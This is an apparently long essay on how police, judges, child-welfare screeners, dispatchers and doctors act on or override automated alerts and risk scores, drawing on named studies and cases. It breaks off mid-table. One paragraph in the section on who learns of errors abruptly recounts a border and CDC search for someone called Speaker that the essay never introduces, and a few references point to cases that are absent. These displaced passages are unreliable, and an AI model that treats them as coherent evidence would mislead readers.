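In Plymouth, Minnesota, an officer checked a match before acting on it and still stopped the wrong car. On 28 June 2026 he received an alert about a stolen New Jersey plate, 34DTM, from a camera made by Flock, which supplies number-plate readers to police. Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) says he looked the plate up in the national crime database. The entry described it as a lost manufacturer's plate that Los Angeles police had reported. Officers found the car, a Range Rover, parked and empty outside a shop. They waited for the driver to return and boxed him in.

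The driver was a motoring journalist testing the car, and his wife was with him. Feder's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* describes four police cars, shouting officers with their hands on their guns, and a tense hour before they sorted out the mistake. The officers told him they had been tracking the car for days.

His plate was 34 10 DTM. The missing plate, 34 03 DTM, had disappeared during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The second pair of digits on these plates is smaller than the rest, and the police entry left it out. According to Feder, the camera system did not register the small digits either. The entry could match any of 100 plates, of which only one was missing. Feder says an officer told him that cameras in Minnesota were tracking four other cars with similar plates that week.

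The officer's database check could not catch this error because the database held the same incomplete number. The camera's photograph was better evidence. Feder writes that it clearly showed the full plate, including the two digits missing from the alert. The word "lost" was another reason for caution, although a thief could have been using a lost plate.

The officers could also have checked the car itself before the stop. It was empty when they found it, and a vehicle's identification number is usually visible through the windscreen. Feder says the number came back clean when they ran it after the stop.

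The FBI's rules for the national database require officers to confirm an entry with the agency that made it before they arrest someone or seize property based on it. The Plymouth officers stopped Feder without arresting him, so that requirement may not have applied. A rule for plate readers should apply earlier and require an officer to compare the photograph with the database entry before any non-urgent stop. The comparison takes a few seconds, and in this case it would have raised an obvious question.

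Plymouth Police Department blamed none of its officers in the report. The officer advised the manufacturer to ask Los Angeles police to correct the entry, and told Feder not to drive the car until the fleet company collected it. He had found the cause of the false alert, but he couldn't stop other police forces from receiving it. On 15 July, Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) described a similar stop in Nebraska, involving another journalist in a press car from the same manufacturer. The journalist wrote that the officer had done exactly what he should have. Even if that is true, someone still has to answer for the faulty entry, and the agency that made it is the obvious candidate because only that agency can correct the record.

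### Matches that put people in jail

San Diego police used a plate-reader match to support other evidence. They were looking for an Alfa Romeo after a man brandished a handgun in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. A witness at a curbside line-up identified Hugo Parra, who had been riding in an Alfa Romeo, and a Flock camera had recorded what looked like the same car. Marx and Hargrove (2026), in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, report that Parra spent nearly a month in jail for a crime he did not commit.

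Parra's lawyer, Alex Coolman, says his client was five miles away at the time of the crime and that the camera recorded its match before any police pursuit began. Coolman says it was obviously the wrong car, because a car cannot be in two places at once. An officer could have noticed this by comparing the photograph's time and place with those of the crime and the pursuit. The police either did not make the comparison or did not act on it.

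A rule requiring corroboration for a match might not have helped Parra, because the police could say they had a witness. The witness and the camera appeared to support each other, but both were wrong. A better rule would also require officers to look for evidence against the match, starting with where the suspect was at the time.

That check would also have helped Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested at her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. Face recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Vagle writes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that Lipps had proof she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and that an investigation before the arrest would readily have found it.

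The software's maker said that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". It is unclear how much corroboration anyone did before the arrest. Police later admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a "partner agency" that had used AI tools. The West Fargo police chief said the department had changed its AI policy. Police apologised for any damage to the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps.

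When one agency runs the search and another seeks the arrest, each may assume that the other has checked the match. A named person, such as the detective who asks for the warrant, should therefore be required to corroborate it. That detective could list the evidence that doesn't come from the match, and a supervisor could refuse any request that lists none.

Vagle argues that AI tools make it easier for police to avoid accountability, partly because nobody can see how the software reached its answer and partly because of automation bias. Automation bias fits this case better, because nobody needed to understand the software to find out where Lipps had been.

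### Face matches on London streets

Officers who use live face recognition have much less time to check a match. Cameras scan people walking past, software compares their faces with a watch list, and officers must decide whether to stop a person before that person disappears into the crowd. London's Metropolitan Police tested the technology between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials and analysed 42 matches for their 2019 *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*.

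| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was correct | 8 |

The officers rejected 38% of the software's matches, so they did not simply follow it. But 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been misidentified. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene" and saw officers on the street act before colleagues in the control room had finished assessing a match.

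The study could count the wrong stops because officers checked the identity of everyone they stopped. Nobody checked the 16 people whose matches officers had rejected or the four who got away, so anywhere from none to all 20 of them could have been wanted. The share of correct matches could therefore be anywhere from 19% (8 of 42) to 67% (28 of 42). It was probably well below 67%, because some of the rejected matches must have been plainly wrong.

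The police objected to the report and preferred to measure false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which was about one in 1,000. Both figures can be true, because few passers-by were on the watch list.

The technology has improved a great deal since then. The Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with about 2,000 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false, which is about 0.5% of all alerts and one for roughly every 300,000 faces scanned.

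About half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest, but officers did not necessarily ignore them. For example, the watch lists include people who have to obey court-imposed conditions, and an officer may stop one of them, find nothing wrong and let them go. To measure how often alerts go unused, a force has to count separately the alerts that officers rejected, those they were too busy to answer and those where they lost the person, because arrest totals don't show these numbers.

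More accurate software also changes which check is most useful. When most matches were wrong, the priority was to stop officers from acting on them too quickly. If only one alert in 200 is false, an officer who rejects an alert on instinct will usually be wrong, so a second opinion on rejections becomes more valuable. Officers should still check a person's identity before an arrest, because even a rare error can put the wrong person in a cell. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them.

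### Who finds out about each error

A person who is wrongly stopped knows about it and has good reason to complain. Feder published an article and obtained the police report, and local television covered his case within two weeks (Hoggard, 2026, *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*). Parra had a lawyer who could point out the problem with the camera evidence, and national newspapers reported on Lipps.

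When an officer ignores a correct match, usually nobody outside the police finds out. The driver of a stolen car won't complain about not being stopped, and the car's owner doesn't know that a camera detected it.

Officials discovered the mistake at Champlain only because they were already looking for Speaker. About twice a day, border staff searched their records for changes to his travel plans. At 12:32 a.m., about six hours after he had crossed, a search showed that he was in the country. The CDC reached him by phone, and he drove to a hospital in New York. His airline booking still showed a flight home on 5 June, so without the searches officials might have kept waiting for another 12 days.

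This difference in visibility can distort how police forces respond to errors. If supervisors hear only about wrong stops, officers learn that it is safer to dismiss a doubtful match. Then one notorious miss, like Speaker's, may lead an agency to change its rules without knowing how often its officers dismiss correct matches.

A force could check officers' judgments by reviewing a random sample of matches every month, including those officers acted on and those they dismissed. The reviewers would see the photograph and the database entry, but not the officer's decision. Number plates would be easy to review, since the photograph usually shows whether the match was right. Faces are harder, because a reviewer may be no better than the officer at telling whether two pictures show the same person, and the force would have to keep images of people it never stopped. It could limit the intrusion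 by keeping only the images that produced an alert and deleting them as soon as the review ends.

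## Risk scores that police, judges and call screeners need reasons to set aside

An officer can check a number-plate match by looking at the car. A risk score is harder to check because it estimates what someone may do in the coming weeks or months. It works like an automated alert when a high score triggers a default action, such as police protection or an investigation. When the score is low, the default is often to do less.

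Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Judges in Kentucky hear a defendant's risk level before they set bail, and call screeners at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score for most of the families reported to them. All of them can set the score aside, but in some cases they have to give a reason or get a supervisor's approval.

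### Thirty-five questions in Spain

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether he had used a weapon and whether he showed controlling behaviour. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and Hemid went home without further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband stabbed her to death about seven weeks later.

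Spain launched VioGén in 2007. San Martín Segura (2023) describes its core as an actuarial algorithm, which estimates risk from statistical patterns in earlier cases. Until 2025, VioGén had five risk levels: "not appreciated" (no particular risk found), low, medium, high and extreme. According to Spain's Equality Ministry, every active case has a level, which can change with the circumstances, and each level carries a set of police measures. Women at extreme risk could get constant police protection, while those at low risk could expect little more than advice, a number to call and occasional contact from an officer.

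An officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the software indicates can raise the risk level but has to record why, while accepting the level requires no explanation. This reverses the usual arrangement with alerts, because the officer who wants to do more is the one who has to explain. An officer in a hurry therefore has a reason to leave a low rating alone.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had offered the government a free, confidential audit several times since 2018. Nothing came of the offers, so in 2021 it began an audit from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a charity for survivors.

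That figure alone doesn't prove blind obedience, because officers who thought hard about every case might still agree with a good score nearly every time. To judge that, an auditor would need to know whether officers kept the rating when they had information that pointed to greater danger. The case files could show this, but an outside auditor can't read them. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely blindly on the result. An officer without that training will find it harder to notice what the questionnaire has missed.

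The women themselves could often point out a mistake, but only 35% of those in the Eticas audit knew their score. A woman who doesn't know that the police have rated her risk as low can't tell them why they are wrong. This is more troubling than the audit's finding that 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén. Women who agree to talk to auditors may be unusually dissatisfied, so that figure is weak evidence about women in general.

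### What the killings reveal about the score

In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the women had a rating of negligible or low risk, according to The Star. That is a serious failure for a system meant to decide who gets protection. It doesn't show that the ratings were worthless, because about 83% of active cases had a negligible or low rating, compared with 56% of the women who were killed.

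Women rated medium or above made up 17% of cases and 44% of those killed, so by a rough calculation they were killed at nearly four times the rate of lower-rated women. The comparison mixes figures from different years. It also probably understates how well the score separates the two groups, because police gave the higher-rated women more protection, which may have saved some of them.

Still, a score that ranks women correctly can be a poor reason to do almost nothing for those it rates low. About 14% of women with a low rating later reported further harm. Some victims' organisations consider a low rating nonsensical because reporting to the police is itself dangerous, as abusers may treat it as a challenge. That is a good argument for giving every woman some protection after she reports, but a weaker one against ranking, since police who rated every woman as high risk would still have to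 choose whom to guard first.

The current system partly addresses this criticism. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*, signed on 15 January 2025, set out a new protocol for assessing and managing risk, which accompanies a new version of the software, VioGén 2. The trade union federation CCOO notes that the protocol abolished the "not appreciated" risk level and kept the other four, and that the software can automatically notify the women and public bodies about open cases. A government reply published by Spain's Congress of Deputies adds that police must reassess the risk when someone reports a breach of a restraining order.

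Abolishing the bottom level should help women whom police would once have sent home without any protective measures. It would not have helped Hemid, who was rated "low", one step above the bottom. Her safety depended on the protection that came with that rating and on the officer's willingness to doubt the rating. States also have duties under European human rights law to protect victims of domestic violence, including those with low scores.

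### A phone call in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, but until 2011 judges could ignore the result. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer would interview them, work out a score and telephone a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 required the call to cover the risk level and recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

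The score came from a simple checklist, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces in full. Having another case pending added seven points. A missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added two. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

A defendant with all four of those marks would score 13, and the judge would hear "moderate" and a recommendation to release. If the officer also could not verify that the defendant had enough income to live on, the score would be 14, and the judge would hear "high" and no recommendation. Judges did not hear the score, so they couldn't know that a defendant had missed the recommendation by one point.

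Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. In some drug cases, however, *Section 218A.135* of the Kentucky Revised Statutes requires a court that denies release to document its reasons.

"Flight risk" explains little about why a judge set aside a low risk score. The Kentucky Revised Statutes require courts to release a low-risk defendant who is likely to appear for trial and unlikely to endanger others. A judge who says only "flight risk" is stating that the defendant falls outside this rule, without explaining what the judge knew that the checklist had left out. Los Angeles police supervisors who closed alerts as showing "no pattern" likewise gave a conclusion without evidence.

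### Cover for the judge

The law changed judges' decisions. Before it, judges set bail without a money condition in only 32% of cases, although 90% of defendants scored as low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared defendants who scored below 14, whom the recommendation covered, with those who scored 14 or more, before and after the change. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points more for the covered group.

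The checklist did not change, so better predictions could not explain the rise in lenient decisions. But some judges may have ignored the risk level before the law required them to hear it. Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper, estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the cases where they had not. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone still increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

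Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In the model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that bail leads to detention × blame for detaining.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, and the judge would receive 10 units of blame if it happened. The expected blame from releasing the defendant is then 2 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and detaining someone brings 3 units of blame, the expected blame from setting bail is 1.5 units, so the judge sets it. If the legislature recommends release and so takes on some of the blame for misconduct, leaving the judge with 7 units, the expected blame from release falls to 1.4 units and the judge releases the same defendant.

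Judges get much more blame for releasing someone who disappears than for jailing someone who would have come to court, because only the first mistake is visible. McKay describes Keith White, who was arrested in Fayette County in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him, but everybody could have seen her error if she had released him and he had disappeared.

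Albright did not observe judges' motives, so other explanations are possible. Some judges, for example, may have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. But the results fit the theory well, particularly for people on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

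Recommendations can also push people towards detention. According to Albright, releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement halved after the agency removed release recommendations from its software, although it changed the risk predictions at the same time. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Anyone who knows of such a case will think carefully before overriding a high score, whether or not they have to give a reason on a form.

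### Back to old habits

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only 4 points, a much smaller effect than Albright found, probably because the two studies measured different things. Many defendants who face money bail pay it, so dropping the condition doesn't change whether they are released.

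Megan Stevenson's earlier study of more than a million Kentucky cases, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the law changed bail decisions noticeably at first, but that judges then drifted back to their previous habits. The additional releases also came with more missed court dates and more crime before trial. So some overrides must have prevented harm, and a judge who set money bail against the recommendation was not necessarily careless or stubborn.

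Judges gradually went back to their earlier practice even though they still had to give a reason for departing from the new default. It's hard to see how this requirement could have stopped them, when a two-word reason was enough and no one checked whether it was true.

The spoken reasons would also not have revealed the law's most uncomfortable side effect, a racial gap in lenient bail. Before June 2011, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at about the same rate. In Albright's 2024 version, the recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. Across all defendants, the gap was 9.3 points, compared with the 3.3 that differences in risk scores would have produced if every judge had followed the recommendation.

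Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less after the law. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson also found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends. The introduction to Albright's 2025 version omits the racial result, so that result deserves more caution than the main finding.

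If the result is right, the law helped white defendants about twice as much as Black defendants, even though every judge in the state could have treated both groups alike and given an honest reason for each override. Someone reading those reasons case by case would have found nothing wrong. The state could see the problem only by comparing override rates across counties, which requires a complete record of decisions but not the reasons for them.

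### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's call screeners have more time and information than Kentucky's judges. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the screener decides whether to "screen in" the call, meaning send it for investigation. Since August 2016, a program has searched the county's records on everyone involved to help screeners decide. It estimates how likely each child is to end up in care and how likely someone is to report the child again. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score.

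If any child's risk score for placement in care is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A screener can still close the case if a supervisor approves.

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong values into the program, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Deliberately showing screeners false scores would have been unethical, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as an accidental experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen.

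| Calls | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Correct score called for the label, after the launch | 71% |
| Screener saw the label | 66% |
| Screener saw the label only because of the fault | 57% |

Screeners and supervisors rejected a third of the cases with the label, so requiring approval did not prevent rejections. They also rejected 43% of the cases that the fault had wrongly labelled, which suggests that they could often tell when something was wrong. This is the best evidence from any of these systems that people can catch a wrong score while it is in use.

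It is also fairly modest. Most of the wrongly labelled families were still investigated. Some of those investigations may have been sensible, because a correct score of 17 would have fallen just short of the label, and because screeners also heard things on the phone that were not in the program's data. But some families were probably investigated because of a database error.

Screeners did better when the fault made a score too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent nearly 60% of the underestimated calls for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, as the county opened a case for more than half of the families in the underestimated group and 15% of the rest.

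Screeners did not need permission to investigate a family with a middling score. They were most accurate when they could depart from the score without approval, and less accurate when they needed a supervisor's signature. This may be a coincidence, since cases whose risk the score underestimated may have been easier to spot. Still, it is a reason to doubt that requiring approval makes overrides better. The requirement may stop some careless rejections of high scores, but it also gives a screener with justified doubts a reason to let the investigation go ahead.

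De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test this, because the county never ran the tool without the approval rule. But one of their results suggests that the rule mattered less than it seems to. Calls whose correct score was high enough for the label went to investigation at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the approval rule had been the main reason for investigating these calls, the rate should have been lower for those that never got the label.

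The researchers credit the screeners' success mainly to the information available to them. Screeners heard the call itself and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which often contained the correct information that the program had failed to read. Similarly, the Spanish officer who filled in Hemid's form could draw on everything she had said at the station. Staff also need to know how to interpret information that contradicts a score, and these screeners had learned the job before the score existed. Someone hired later might rely on the score more, and the study covers only the period to December 2017.

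### Overrides and race

Overrides seem to have widened a racial gap in Kentucky, but they narrowed one in Allegheny County. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of the county's screening decisions and interviewed the staff. Following the program alone would have produced a 20% difference between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The screeners' own decisions cut the difference to 9%. The screeners said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for information the program could not take into account.

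De-Arteaga and colleagues found smaller changes when they compared decisions before and after the launch. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and screeners seemed about equally willing to follow high scores for both groups.

A narrower gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, because closing the cases of Black children who were in danger would also make the figures look fairer while leaving those children worse off. Checking for this would require following the children whose cases screeners closed against the program's advice, so those decisions are worth recording even if nobody trusts the explanations. The contrast with Kentucky also makes it unwise to claim that human discretion generally corrects bias or generally adds to it. A county's screeners work in one office under the same supervisors, while Kentucky's judges are elected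 by different voters across the state.

### "Just like I thought"

In *"Just Like I Thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations contradicted the officers' intuitive professional judgement, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement. Explanations did not affect their trust.

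An officer of this kind will reject bad advice if their own judgement is good, but will feel just as sure when poor judgement leads them to reject good advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar pattern among judges in Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light but discounted ones that were mistakenly heavy.

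The Dutch officers were responding to a mock-up, and the experiment did not test what happens when officers have to justify rejecting the advice. But if officers have usually made up their minds before they see the advice, a reason they write afterwards, even a sincere one, will mostly describe the opinion they started with. The requirement to give a reason would then not have changed the decision.

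Kentucky's spoken reasons look like that. Bail decisions changed in 2011, but the recommendation and the duty to give a reason arrived together, and the recommendation alone can explain Albright's results. In Spain, the duty may have discouraged officers from raising ratings that were too low, though nobody has measured how many would have raised them if it had been easier. Allegheny County's rule is stricter because a supervisor can refuse, but De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report how often supervisors did so. None of the three places tested the requirement by applying it to some staff and not others, as medical researchers have done in a randomised trial of written reasons.

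De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to answer to other people reduced automation bias, but a form that nobody reads provides little such accountability.

Police could ask officers for their own rating before showing them the software's, which would make it harder to supply a reason as an afterthought. In a case like Hemid's, the officer would first record how dangerous the husband seemed. If the software's rating differed, the officer would have to explain the final choice, even if that choice was to accept the software's lower rating. A supervisor could then read only the disagreements, which would be far fewer than all the cases. Officers might learn to guess the software's rating and write that down to avoid having to explain a difference, but the police would soon notice because the disagreements would disappear.

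## Trials of alerts and required reasons in medicine

Medical researchers have tested alerts and required reasons in randomised trials, which assign them to staff or cases by chance. If outcomes differ between the groups, the alert or required reason is probably the cause. Police forces and courts have little evidence of this quality. The closest medical equivalent to their work is emergency dispatch, where staff decide whom to send within a minute or two, based on what a caller tells them.

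### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest during a call can send a doctor with the ambulance and tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more of these calls.

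The software monitored calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. Dispatchers could also ignore the alert, and the published description doesn't mention any duty to give a reason.

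The main comparison covered 654 calls in which a national registry confirmed the cardiac arrest. It left out false alerts and calls where someone had already started CPR.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

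None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. Dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it, and 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software suppressed it.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' judgements that a caller was describing an arrest.

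If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more people who didn't need one, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That would have increased the number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens by 2.7%. This would probably be worthwhile, but only some of the 54 patients would have survived, and the trial did not measure whether other patients would have waited longer, as 911 callers did in Chicago.

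Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts. They wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that the dispatchers needed to have confidence in the software and receive fewer false alerts. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the software did not explain its predictions. The lack of explanations may not have mattered much, since explanations did not change how much Dutch police officers trusted a predictive policing system they tried out.

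The alerts also could not have helped much, because without them dispatchers missed only 32 of the 336 cardiac arrests that the software had detected, or 9.5%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, more than the alerts could have achieved even if dispatchers had obeyed every one. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in recognition to a 7-point rise, so the alerts may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

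The dispatchers still missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues do not report why. Requiring a reason for ignoring the alert might have made some dispatchers reconsider, but it might also have distracted them during the call. An emergency service could ask dispatchers for their reasons after the call, when the question could no longer delay the ambulance.

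### When a prescription sets off an alert

Doctors get far more alerts than dispatchers do. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against details such as the patient's allergies and other drugs, and displays an alert if the order breaks a rule. A "soft stop" lets the doctor continue anyway, while a "hard stop" blocks the order.

Doctors override most soft stops. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may be dangerous together and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found a rate of 90%.

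It is harder to say how many of these overrides are mistakes. In a typical study, pharmacists or doctors read a sample of patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. Hospitals use different alerts and reviewers apply different criteria, so an average would mean little.

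Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

Nearly 80% of the alerts warned that the patient was already getting the same drug. Some of these appeared because doctors had to combine tablets of different strengths to reach a dose, such as nine milligrams of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The software could treat each addition as a duplicate.

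Two pharmacists assessed 307 overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although some types were far more common than others in practice. Weighting by how often doctors overrode each type raises the share judged appropriate to about 87%.

The pharmacists approved overrides of allergy alerts much less often. They approved 23 of the 37 drug-allergy overrides they examined (62%), and 16 of 37 (43%) for a related type of alert about new drug allergies. If the 62% rate held for all the drug-allergy alerts, doctors wrongly overrode about 4,200 of them in two and a half years. That estimate rests on only 37 cases, but even a fraction of it would be alarming, since an allergic reaction can kill. Drug-allergy alerts made up 0.3% of the total, so doctors could easily miss them among the warnings about duplicate tablets.

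A hospital could lower its override rate without necessarily making patients safer. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other study, with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The death rate was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

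### What doctors type in the box

The Riyadh hospitals required doctors to choose a reason for each override from a menu, and doctors could then type one as well. However, doctors could use the menu to avoid the requirement.

| Reason recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
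| "Physician clinical judgement" | 5.5% |
| Other menu options | 5.4% |
| Typed text | 0.3% |

Doctors at these hospitals had to explain their overrides, and millions of records show that they complied, but very few of those records contain an explanation. The two most common entries, which together account for 81% of overrides, contain no reason. Doctors typed something 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

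Elsewhere, doctors more often choose a plausible reason. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in US primary care. Doctors selected "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% of them and typed an explanation for 3.6%. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk of problems such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts in 2020, and that "will monitor" was also the most common reason there.

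"Will monitor" is a useful reason for a doctor to give when overriding an alert, because someone can check whether the monitoring happened. If a doctor says they will watch a patient's blood pressure, the hospital's computer can search for a reading a week later and send a reminder if there isn't one. "Physician approved override" can't be checked against anything. Police supervisors who close an alert could also make promises that can be checked, such as to ride along with the officer the next month.

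Typed reasons can also help alert designers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert recommending treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and typed 98 comments. Some said that another doctor was responsible for the patient's blood pressure or that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. Others disagreed with the advice or said that the alert disrupted their work. When another doctor is responsible, a designer could send the alert to that doctor instead, which would do more good than asking the wrong doctor to justify ignoring it.

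### A note that colleagues could read

The best evidence that requiring a reason can change decisions comes from a trial on antibiotics, which Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The trial covered infections such as acute bronchitis and flu, for which doctors often prescribe antibiotics even though guidelines advise against them.

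The researchers randomised 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months:

- **Suggested alternatives.** A pop-up said that antibiotics were generally not appropriate and offered other treatments.
- **Accountable justification.** A prompt asked the clinician to type a reason for prescribing the antibiotic. The reason then appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record stated that they had given no justification. Cancelling the prescription avoided the note altogether.
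- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

All the clinicians, including the control group, also received education about the guidelines. The table shows how often they prescribed antibiotics for these infections.

| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with control |
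|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

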